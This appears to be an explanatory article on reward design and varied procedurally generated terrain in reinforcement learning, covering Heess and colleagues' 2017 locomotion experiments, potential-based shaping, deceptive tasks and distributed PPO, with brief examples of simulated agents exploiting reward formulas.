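# Simple rewards and varied training environments in reinforcement learning

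## Reward functions and training environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher scores, without being shown the right action. The designer can influence what the agent learns mainly through the reward function, the formula that produces the score, and the environment, the world in which the agent makes its attempts.

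Researchers have usually trained walking robots and simulated bodies by adjusting the reward function until the desired movement emerges. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind proposed working on the environment instead. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, they argued that a simple reward for moving forward, together with sufficiently varied terrain, can lead agents to run, jump, crouch and turn.

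### The training loop

*Walker2D*, a standard task in the free software library Gym, illustrates the basic terms. It simulates a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. At each step the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six leg joints, and the speeds at which the body and its joints are moving. The agent then chooses an action, which consists of six torques, one per joint. The simulator computes the next 0.008 seconds of motion and returns a new observation and a reward. According to Gym, the reward has three parts: forward speed, a fixed survival bonus for each step on which the walker is still up, and a deduction for large torques.

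The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An episode is one attempt at the task. In Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, the walker's episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time, and ends early if the torso tilts more than one radian (about 57 degrees) from upright. The walker then returns to a starting posture and tries again.

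Training tries to raise the sum of rewards over an episode, which is the return, and pays no special regard to the reward at any single step. The discounted version, as in OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The mathematical reason for $\gamma$ is that an endless sum of rewards could otherwise grow without limit. It also has a practical effect on the walker. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and 100 steps is only 0.8 seconds. A run-up costs effort now and brings its reward after the landing, so a discount factor that is too low can make a good jump look like a bad bargain.

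### How trial and error changes the policy

At the start of training, the network's weights are random and the walker falls over almost at once. In a simulator, falling uses only computing time, and many copies of the walker can practice in parallel. The policy itself makes the attempts vary. For each joint, the network typically outputs an average torque and a spread, and the software draws the actual torque at random from a bell curve with that average and spread. The same posture therefore leads to slightly different movements, some of which work better than others.

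Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that Heess and colleagues used, turn those differences into learning. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ for the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average return. The direction in which to change the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,(R_t - b_t)\Big]$$

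Here $R_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards, and $b_t$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the return expected from that state. Suppose the baseline for some posture is 40. If the walker pushes off hard and the rest of the episode brings 55, the difference is +15 and the update makes that push more likely in that posture. A return of 25 would make it less likely. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, warns that the return of one episode is a noisy measure of each action in it, because a good push and an irrelevant twitch of the other leg get credit for the same result. Algorithms therefore average over many steps before each update.

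This procedure makes movements more likely if they preceded a higher return. It doesn't refer to legs, ground or jumping, so a designer who wants the walker to jump has to encourage jumping through either the reward function or the training environment.

### Two ways to get a jump

The direct way to teach jumping is to write a reward that describes it. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017), in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, gave the difficulty of putting even a jump into words as a motive for their work. A reward for torso height could produce a walker that stretches up and stands still, and a reward for upward speed could produce one that bounces on the spot. Rewarding every moment with both feet off the ground would also reward toppling forward, because a falling body briefly leaves the ground. The designer can block each of these behaviours with another term, but each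 added term needs a weight that balances it against the others.

The designer can also teach leaping indirectly, by keeping the reward for forward speed and putting a gap in the track. A walker that steps into the gap stops making progress and collects little or no further reward. One that happens to push off harder and lands on the far side keeps earning reward for the rest of the episode. The return of that attempt is above the baseline, so the update raises the probability of the torques that led to the leap, although the formula has no term for leaping. For this to work, the walker must be able to observe the ground ahead. Some of its random attempts must also get across, which will almost never happen if every gap is wide. The designer also gives up control over style, since any movement that clears the gap at the same speed earns the same reward.

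A reward like this is a *simple reward*: one short formula, dominated by progress on the task and kept the same on every terrain. It may contain minor terms, as the walker's deduction for torque shows. A *shaping term* is a part of the reward that the designer adds to steer how the agent does the task or to make the task easier to learn. Some literature uses the word more strictly. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) defines reward shaping as a change that speeds up learning without altering which policy is best. Only certain terms come with that guarantee. The standard result, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) credits to Ng and colleagues, concerns an added term of the form

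$$f(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function that scores states, $s$ is the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. Whatever the agent gains by entering a high-scoring state it gives back on leaving, so it cannot profit by going round in circles. A deduction for torque does not have this form. It changes which gait is best, if only slightly, and so do most of the terms that engineers add to make a robot move smoothly.

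Rewards also differ in how often they give the agent information. A *sparse* reward is zero nearly all the time, while a *dense* one varies from step to step and so guides the agent along the way. *RDA* (2026) uses both as baselines on current robot benchmarks. Its sparse reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Its dense rewards are formulas that the benchmark developers wrote by hand, with terms for distance to the goal, balance or the tracking of an object. A simple reward can also be dense. Forward speed is an example, because a walker that moves slightly faster gets a higher reward within a fraction of a second. Success with forward speed is therefore weak evidence that simple rewards will work on tasks where the only simple reward available is a 1 at the end.

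*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared adding shaping rewards with altering the training environment, using agents that had to learn without being reset to a starting state after each attempt. Every agent received a reward of 100 for completing the task. Some also received shaping rewards, for instance for getting closer to the goal, while others trained in an environment altered to make learning easier. The agents from the altered environments did better on the test version of every task, and poorly chosen shaping rewards led agents to worse solutions. This only partly supports the idea that an environment can provide guidance that usually comes from the reward, because making an environment easier to learn in is different from making it more varied.

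A short reward formula can hide a good deal of manual work on the environment. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, listed what engineers tune by hand besides the reward: the form of the observations and actions, the starting states, the conditions that end an episode early, and the order of difficulty. On three standard simulated tasks, they then replaced one hand-made choice at a time with a plain default, retrained, and scored the result in an untuned version of the task.

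| Training condition | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hand-made choices kept | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Plain action format | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Plain observation format | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. The humanoid kept about two thirds of its score without its dense reward, but less than a tenth when failed episodes no longer ended early. For the four-legged robot, the dense reward mattered a great deal and ending episodes early made no difference. The hand needed varied starting states, which helped the humanoid but not the four-legged robot. When an agent learns a skill from a simple reward, its success may therefore depend on other training choices, and the ones that matter may differ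 between bodies.

### Varied environments, robustness and generalisation

The walker would learn very little from a single gap in a fixed place, because it could get across by repeating one sequence of movements. Designers avoid this with *procedural generation*, in which a program builds a new environment for each episode by drawing its features at random from set ranges. For the walker, these features could be the number, width and spacing of the gaps. *DiscoGen* (2026) gives the usual rationale that agents trained on a whole distribution of levels learn to handle that distribution, whereas agents trained on a few fixed levels tend to fit only those levels.

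Let the context $c$ stand for everything that varies between environments. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), the context sets physical properties such as gravity and friction, and the reward function stays the same. Training draws contexts from one distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(c)$, and testing from another, $p_{\text{eval}}(c)$. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the context more broadly, so that it can also change the starting state and the reward. The DeepMind proposal fits the narrower definition because it makes $p_{\text{train}}$ broad and keeps the reward fixed.

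*Generalisation* is a policy's performance in new environments, whether they come from the training distribution (a new arrangement of gaps of familiar widths) or from outside it (gaps wider than any in training). *Robustness* is how well the policy keeps performing under disturbances or conditions it did not train on, such as slippery ground, weaker motors or a shove. The two terms overlap, and usage varies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025), for example, counts good performance in unseen scenarios as part of robustness.

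*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests generalisation and robustness separately. The generalisation test gives the trained agent one attempt at each of 1,000 randomly drawn grid mazes held out for testing, and measures the share it solves. The robustness test uses a two-legged walker on six classes of terrain, with 128 courses in each class, and measures average return. A solve rate is easy to interpret, but average return is less so, because a walker can score moderately well by doing half of every course or by finishing some courses and falling at the start of others.

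### The claim in three parts

Heess and colleagues' premise is that "rich and robust behaviours will emerge from simple reward functions", provided that the environment is rich and diverse enough. In their discussion, they add that they do not claim environmental variation will be sufficient. The premise still combines several claims that can be true or false independently and need different experiments to test.

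An agent learns to jump, crouch or turn although no term in its reward refers to these skills. This is the easiest claim to establish. A demonstration is nearly enough, as long as the skill appears in repeated training runs and the reward formula contains no hidden description of it. Training with the same reward on flat ground would show whether the terrain is responsible.

To test whether training on varied terrain makes behaviour more robust, researchers must compare policies trained on varied terrain with policies trained on plain terrain, under conditions that were absent from both kinds of training. A video of a walker clearing hurdles is not enough, because the same walker may still fall on ice.

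Training on varied terrain may make behaviour less dependent on the details of the reward. Locomotion is notorious for gaits that change when the reward changes slightly, and Heess and colleagues suggested that this may be a form of overfitting. In a narrow setting, many peculiar ways of moving earn about the same reward, so a small change in the formula can switch the agent from one to another. Varied terrain widens the differences in return between good and bad solutions, and the solutions that still do well should be those that work across many settings. This reasoning is plausible, but Heess and colleagues did not test it. They kept one reward formula for each body and varied the terrain, so their results bear on emergence and robustness. A test would use several versions of the reward, each on both plain and varied terrain, to see whether the resulting behaviours differ less on the varied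 terrain.

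## What a forward-progress reward pays for

Heess and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged planar walker, a quadruped and a humanoid, each with its own reward formula. Forward speed is the main term in all three formulas, but they also include terms for things like posture, effort and position on the track. The formulas differ because Heess and colleagues adapted them from earlier work, and they did not tune them carefully.

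### The three formulas

The planar walker's reward at each step is

$$r = 10\,v_x + 0.5\,n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\,\|u\|^2$$

Here $v_x$ is speed along the track, and $n_z$ measures how upright the torso is, from 1 (upright) to −1 (upside down). $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet, and the third term reduces the reward whenever that height differs from 1.2 metres. $I[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a torso less than 0.3 metres above the feet reduces the reward by another 10. The last term penalises the sum of the squared joint torques $u$, so doubling a torque quadruples its penalty.

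The quadruped has a shorter formula:

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\|u\|^2$$

Dividing the walker's reward by 10 gives exactly these three terms plus the two for torso height. The factor of 10 doesn't change which behaviour is best, and the training software divided all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation anyway.

For the humanoid, the reward is

$$r = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2 + v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\|u\|^2 + 0.02$$

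Speed above $v_{\max}$, usually 4 metres per second, adds no reward. The second term is a small penalty on horizontal speed in any direction, $y$ is the distance from the centre line of the track, and the final 0.02 is a survival bonus.

Forward speed appears in every formula, so it can be used as a common unit. The table shows roughly how much forward speed, in metres per second, has the same value as each of the other items for one step.

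| Item | Planar walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso upside down instead of upright (cost) | 0.1 | 0.1 | no term |
| Torso 0.4 m below the target height (cost) | 0.04 | no term | no term |
| Torso less than 0.3 m above the feet (cost) | more than 1 | no term | no term |
| Body 1 m from the centre line (cost) | cannot occur | no term | 0.05 |
| Not having fallen (gain) | no term | no term | 0.02 |

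In their main text, Heess and colleagues write that they penalised both the quadruped and the humanoid for deviating from the centre of the track, but the quadruped's reward formula in their appendix has no such penalty. One of the two must be wrong. Neither version rewards the quadruped for turning, and only the version with the penalty slightly reduces its reward when it moves sideways to get around a wall.

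The walker's formula even penalises crouching, since lowering the torso by 0.4 metres reduces the reward by 0.4 per step. But a walker that keeps moving at 1 metre per second under a platform still receives 10 per step for its speed, so it loses much less reward by crouching than by stopping.

The humanoid's formula has no posture term, and its survival bonus is only as large as the reward for moving forward at two centimetres per second. The humanoid stays upright mainly because of a rule outside the formula. Heess and colleagues tried one version that ended the episode when the distance between head and feet fell below 0.9 metres, and another that ended it when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Under either version, a humanoid that falls loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected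 solutions, describes a similar simulated humanoid that had no minimum height. It fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground. That is a good solution if the task is to move forward, and it shows how much of the requirement to walk had come from the termination rule.

### Speed adds up to distance

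Let $x_t$ be the body's position along the track at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ the duration of a step. The average speed during a step is the change in position divided by $\Delta t$, so without discounting

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} v_{x,t}\,\Delta t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (x_{t+1} - x_t) = x_T - x_0$$

When the speed term is summed over an episode, each position between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The speed term therefore rewards the distance between start and finish, regardless of how the body covered it. Since episodes have a time limit, going faster usually means getting further.

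A jump earns reward only for the forward distance it covers and the further progress it makes possible. Turning reduces the reward at first, because a body moving at 60 degrees to the track is rewarded for only half its speed, and one moving sideways gets no reward. Turning increases the total reward only if it lets the body reach track that it could not otherwise reach.

Because backward movement earns a negative reward, a body that paces up and down loses on each return leg what it gained on the way out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what happens without that deduction. They trained agents to reach a goal on small grid maps using PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that Heess and colleagues also used in a distributed form. One group of agents received a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal,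 with no deduction for steps away from it. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares indefinitely would earn these agents about 2, discounted to the start, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. None of the 20 training runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops in almost every test episode.

The humanoid's speed cap does not create this problem, because it limits the reward for fast forward movement but not the deduction for backward movement. A round trip can therefore at best break even.

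### Detours and retreats

With discounting, it also matters when progress happens. Heess and colleagues do not give their discount factor, so the examples below use 0.99, a common choice. They assume that a body moving forwards earns 1 per time step and that episodes have no time limit, and they leave out the minor reward terms unless noted.

Suppose that a wall blocks the track and the quadruped needs 50 steps of sideways movement to get around it. Those steps earn nothing, and afterwards it earns 1 per step:

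$$0.99^{50} \times \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} \approx 0.605 \times 100 \approx 60$$

An open track would be worth 100, and standing in front of the wall is worth 0. A detour of 50 steps would be worth about 60, and one of 200 steps about 13. A detour that carries no penalty is always worth more than standing still, however long it takes. The minor reward terms change this only a little. A humanoid that spends the 50-step detour two metres from the centre line loses 0.2 per step, which reduces the detour's value by about 8.

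The humanoid's survival bonus has a similarly small effect on risky moves. Standing safely at the edge of a gap forever earns 0.02 per step, or 2 in total. If a successful leap leads to steady running at 1 metre per second, worth about 100, leaping is the better choice when it succeeds more than about one time in fifty.

A dead end is different, because the body has to go backwards to leave it, and backward steps earn negative reward. Let it retreat for $k$ steps at −1 each and then move forward at +1 per step along a clear route. The total is

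$$-\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\gamma^k - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

This is positive only if $\gamma^k$ is greater than one half. At a discount factor of 0.99, the longest retreat worth making is 68 steps. For the Gym walker, whose steps last 0.008 seconds, that is about half a second of walking backwards. If the way out requires a longer retreat, standing in the dead end forever has a higher discounted return, even if the rest of the track is endless. If the route also includes 50 sideways steps, the longest worthwhile retreat falls to 47 steps.

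How long the body can retreat and still gain more reward than it loses depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.999, the limit is 692 steps. Without discounting, it is 499 steps in a 1,000-step episode. A forward-speed reward can therefore make a long retreat a net loss even for an agent that has learned perfectly, but much of this effect comes from discounting.

### Deceptive tasks

An agent may also fail to learn to retreat when retreating would increase its return. A useful retreat requires many coordinated backward steps, which random variation in the actions rarely produces. As a crude illustration, if every step had an independent one-in-two chance of going backwards, 40 backward steps in a row would happen about once in a trillion attempts. An agent that backs up only ten steps and then moves forward to the wall again gets a slightly lower return than one that stayed there, so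 the update makes backing up less likely.

*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) describes a small experiment in which a point moves on a plane and receives the change in its $y$ coordinate as its reward. To avoid a trap in its way, the point must first move left or right and slightly backwards. Getting stuck in the trap yields 0.65, while the best route yields 3.7. Since the reward is much higher for the better outcome, an agent that ends up in the trap has failed to search well enough.

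Researchers in evolutionary computation call such tasks deceptive because following improvements in the score leads the search away from the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied deception with a simulated robot in mazes. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes altered copies of the neural networks with the best scores. One version gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal. The second, called novelty search, based the score only on how far a robot's final position was from those of other robots. A control version assigned scores at random.

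| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, scoring robots by their progress towards the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. The progress score had no discounting and counted only the final position, so a robot that reached the goal got the top score however long its detour. The objective was therefore sound, and the failures came from the search. Novelty search is not a general remedy, though. With two walls removed, the robot could always end up somewhere new by wandering into empty space, and novelty search did hardly better than the progress score.

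Rewarding distance can hinder learning to walk. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot and measured how far it travelled in 15 seconds. Runs that rewarded distance averaged 2.88 metres, while novelty search averaged 4.04. More than 40% of the distance-rewarded runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, presumably because lunging forward and falling scores better than a clumsy first attempt at stepping. But these controllers could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground, so the result may not apply to robots with better sensors.

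Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used a humanoid and much larger networks in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On open ground, rewarding distance worked better than searching for novelty alone. They then placed a small three-sided enclosure just in front of the humanoid and rewarded forward distance. The algorithm that followed only the reward got stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves, while versions that also searched for novelty avoided it. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, got comparable results on strongly deceptive control tasks by keeping a large archive of different behaviours and alternating between improving them and looking for new ones.

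None of these experiments used the policy-gradient algorithm of Heess and colleagues, so the failure rates do not carry over directly, but they do show that terrain can hinder a progress reward as well as help it. The 2017 courses contained hurdles, gaps, uneven ground, platforms and walls to walk around, and Heess and colleagues describe no dead ends. The quadruped and humanoid also received terrain heights up to 5.6 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side, so the end of a wall would often have been within view. Success on these courses is evidence about obstacles that a body can go over, under or around, but it tells us little about obstacles that require going a long way back.

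### Potential-based shaping

Progress bonuses have a bad reputation in reinforcement learning, partly because an agent that received a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of the potential-based form $F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ avoid this problem because they leave the best policy unchanged. In navigation, the potential $\Phi$ is often the negative of the distance to the goal.

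The proof takes one line. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the terms in between cancel. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero in every state that ends an episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount. As Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this preserves the order of all policies and not just the identity of the best one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the converse: if the designer knows nothing about the environment or its rewards, no other form of bonus offers the guarantee, apart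 from rescaling the whole reward or adding a constant to it.

This theorem concerns a bonus added to another reward that defines the task. It therefore does not justify forward-speed rewards, even though speed is also a difference between two states. If the other reward is zero everywhere, exact potential-based shaping gives every policy the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, whether the body runs, stands still or falls over.

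A forward-speed reward does rank policies, and the algebra shows where the ranking comes from. Set $\Phi$ equal to the position $x$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping bonus into plain progress, $x_{t+1} - x_t$, and a remainder, $(\gamma - 1)\,x_{t+1}$. Rearranging this and adding up the discounted progress over an endless run gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (x_{t+1} - x_t) = -x_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t x_{t+1}$$

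The starting position is fixed, so policies differ only in the last term, a weighted average of the body's positions with the heaviest weights on the earliest ones. Exact shaping would cancel this term. The 68-step limit also follows from the formula, since a retreat lowers the early positions, which count most. Without discounting, progress and the shaping bonus are identical on every step but the last. On that step, the zero-potential rule would subtract all the distance covered, while a plain progress reward subtracts nothing.

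The designer of a walker therefore needs another justification for the progress reward, and the obvious one is that moving forward is the task. If the aim is to reach the end of a course, the designer could instead reward finishing and add potential-based shaping to make learning easier. Any route to the finish would then be worth more than standing in a dead end, even if the walker had to backtrack a long way.

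The theorem doesn't cover the minor terms either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies humanoid locomotion, distinguishes direct rewards, which depend on the current value of $\Phi$ at every step, from potential-based ones, which depend on improvement in it. The walker's uprightness term is direct because it rewards every step spent upright. A potential-based version would give one reward for getting up and a penalty for falling over. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at each step can favour longer episodes, which is the intended effect of a survival bonus. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the theorem's guarantee extends to potentials that change over time, but a 2015 method for converting any reward into potential-based form can still change the best policy.

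Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only which behavior is best, not what an agent will learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as giving the learner $\Phi$ as its initial estimate of future reward. Shaping can therefore help the agent or send it the wrong way, depending on how good that estimate is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on a nine-by-nine grid crossed by a line of lava with a single opening, using a new map for every episode. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other on the shortest path around the lava. Each condition had ten runs, and the agent saw only a seven-by-seven area around itself.

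| Bonus | Final success rate | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning, though its advantage over no bonus was barely statistically significant in this condition. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning, but it led many more agents into the lava early in training. Under the zero-potential rule, stepping into lava halfway to the goal brings an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step forward. Over the whole episode, the bonuses give no advantage to ending in lava, but an untrained agent has yet to learn that. The shortest-path potential did worse on an easier map with a wall in place of the lava and a smaller field of view, where three of its ten runs never learned the task, while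 all ten runs without a bonus did.

Forward speed on a track measures progress in a straight line. It requires only the body's position, but it rewards moving straight ahead even when an obstacle is in the way. Measuring progress along the shortest path requires a map. A program that generates the terrain already has one, but using it puts knowledge about each obstacle back into the reward.

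## The 2017 experiments on running, jumping and turning

Heess and colleagues gave their agents information about the obstacles through observations rather than through the reward. The agents could sense the shape of the nearby ground but had to discover jumping, crouching and turning by trial and error. This required a learning algorithm that could process a very large number of attempts.

### Bodies and courses

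Heess and colleagues simulated all three bodies in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how forces and contacts move jointed bodies. They describe each body by its degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. The planar walker has nine. Six are leg joints, each with a torque that the policy chooses. The other three are the torso's position along the track, its height and its tilt, which the policy can influence only by moving the legs. The humanoid is much harder to control because its policy has to coordinate 21 torques and the body can fall in any direction.

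| Body | Degrees of freedom | Controlled joints | Terrain it could sense | Training terrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar walker | 9 | 6 | 2 m behind to 8 m ahead | Hurdles, gaps, platforms, variable terrain, combinations of these |
| Quadruped | 12 | 8 | 1.2 m behind to 5.6 m ahead, 4 m to each side | Gaps, slalom walls, variable terrain, a mix of climbable and avoidable obstacles |
| Humanoid | 28 | 21 | Same as quadruped | Hurdles, gaps, slalom walls, variable terrain, mixtures of these |

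The courses resemble levels of a platform game. The body has to jump or climb over hurdles of varying height and width, and jump across gaps. Variable terrain combines features such as ramps, gaps and hills. The body must walk around slalom walls, and it can either jump onto platforms that hover above the ground or crouch underneath them.

Procedural generation gave every episode a new sequence of obstacles with new dimensions, so even a course with only hurdles was different each time. Heess and colleagues trained some policies on a single type of terrain, others on a different type in each episode, and others on courses that combined several types. On most courses the difficulty stayed about the same, but on some the obstacles gradually became harder. The phrase "rich environment" covers all of these arrangements, although some gave the agent much more variety than others.

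### Sensing the ground ahead

Each agent received two sets of observations. Proprioceptive observations, which describe the agent's own body, included joint angles and speeds for all three bodies. The quadruped and humanoid also had simulated sensors for the torso's velocity, acceleration and rotation, and for contact at the feet and legs. The humanoid had torque sensors in its lower limbs too. Exteroceptive observations, which describe the body's surroundings, gave its position relative to the centre of the track and the height of the terrain around it.

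The walker received 50 terrain height readings, evenly spaced about 20 centimetres apart along the track. A separate set of readings gave the height of any platforms, because a single number cannot describe both the ground and a platform above it. The quadruped and humanoid needed a two-dimensional grid of readings to get around walls. Heess and colleagues spaced these readings further apart at greater distances from the body to limit the number of inputs. For a humanoid running at 4 metres per second, the speed at which its reward was capped, the grid covered the next 1.4 seconds of track.

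The simulator represents the ground as small cells, each with one height, so a body can move forward slightly without any of its height readings changing. Because this would make it hard to time a take-off, the agents also received their distance to the centre of the next cell in the sampling grid.

The simulator gave the agents the terrain heights directly, which is much easier than seeing. They did not have to interpret images, and a wall did not hide the ground behind it. The 2017 results are therefore about learning to move when good information about the terrain is already available. *dm_control* (2020) describes a library of similar locomotion tasks that DeepMind researchers built later, including one in which a humanoid runs down a corridor and uses vision to find its way around walls.

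### A network in two parts

The policy network also had separate parts for body and terrain. The first received only the proprioceptive observations, while the second received only the exteroceptive ones and modulated what the first did. Heess and colleagues wanted to separate the basic skill of moving from reading the terrain and steering. They found that this network learned much faster than an ordinary one in which every input feeds into the same layers, though they give no figures.

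The idea came from an earlier project, *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016), in which Heess, Wayne and colleagues built a low-level network modelled loosely on the spinal cord and a high-level one modelled on the brain's cortex. The low-level network received only observations of the body and produced the joint torques. The high-level network received all observations and sent the low-level one a control signal, which changed every ten steps for the snake and the quadruped. They first trained both networks together to move the body towards random targets, with a reward based on distance. Then they froze the low-level network and trained a new high-level network for each harder task, in which the agent received no reward until it succeeded.

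They did this to improve exploration. Random torques at individual joints mostly make a body twitch, and the twitches largely cancel out. When they applied such noise to a simulated swimming snake, it barely moved in 4,000 steps. When they instead fed random signals into the trained low-level network, the snake swam along smooth and varied paths, which made it far more likely to come across a distant target by chance. With the pretrained network, the snake learned both of its harder tasks, while policies trained from scratch learned neither.

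The 2017 agents learned from scratch, with random variation again added separately at each joint. They presumably managed without pretraining because their reward was dense and some obstacles were easy enough to clear by chance. The harder 2016 tasks had neither advantage. The two-part network also gave the 2017 agents some useful structure before training began.

### How distributed PPO works

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in any one round of training. Heess and colleagues developed a distributed version, DPPO, which spreads the work over many parallel processes called workers. A central process, the chief, keeps the shared network weights.

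Each worker runs the current policy on its own randomly generated courses and records what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received. The worker splits this record into windows of $K$ steps. It then estimates the advantage of each action, which is the return minus the baseline. In its basic form the estimate is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^K V(s_{t+K}) - V(s_t)$$

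where $V$, a second neural network, supplies the baseline. The sum counts the rewards that the agent actually received within the window, and the next term stands in for everything after it. If a window closes while the walker is in mid-air over a gap, the reward for landing has not arrived yet. The take-off then gets proper credit only if $V$ has already learned that flying forward at that height and speed usually ends well.

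The worker next looks for a change in the policy that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. It does so by raising

$$J(\theta) = \sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}\,\hat{A}_t \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_{\text{old}}\,|\,\pi_\theta\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi_\theta$ is the one under revision. If a push had an advantage of 15 and the revised policy makes it 20% more likely, its contribution rises from 15 to 18.

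Without the second term, the worker could keep increasing the probability of whatever had worked in this batch. But the data came from the old policy, and they become less informative as the new policy moves away from it. A walker that changes its stride, for example, will reach the next hurdle in postures that it has hardly tried before. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance counts against the change. For two bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and averages that differ by $\delta$, the divergence is

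$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the revised policy shifts the average torque at each of the walker's six joints by a tenth of the spread, the divergence is $6 \times 0.005 = 0.03$. A shift by the full spread gives 3, a hundred times as much. The penalty on divergence is therefore close to zero for small corrections but very large for a completely new movement.

The designer sets a target for how much the policy should change per round, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the actual change is well above the target and falls when it is well below. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), published the same month, the weight doubles when the change exceeds 1.5 times the target and halves when it falls below the target divided by 1.5. Schulman and colleagues tried targets between 0.003 and 0.03. Heess and colleagues added an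 extra penalty once the change passes twice the target, and a rule that makes a worker stop revising the policy for that round once the change passes four times the target.

Each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient, the direction in which to move the shared weights, and sends it to the chief. The chief averages these gradients, takes one step and sends the new weights back to the workers. They repeat this several times on the same batch of data, and the chief can take a step without waiting for a few slow workers. The workers then improve $V$ in the same way, by moving its predictions closer to the returns they estimated from the data. Heess and colleagues also tried letting workers update the weights without waiting for one another, but synchronised averaging worked better. The workers also had to share the statistics used to rescale observations, because otherwise the network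 could receive different inputs for the same hurdle from different workers.

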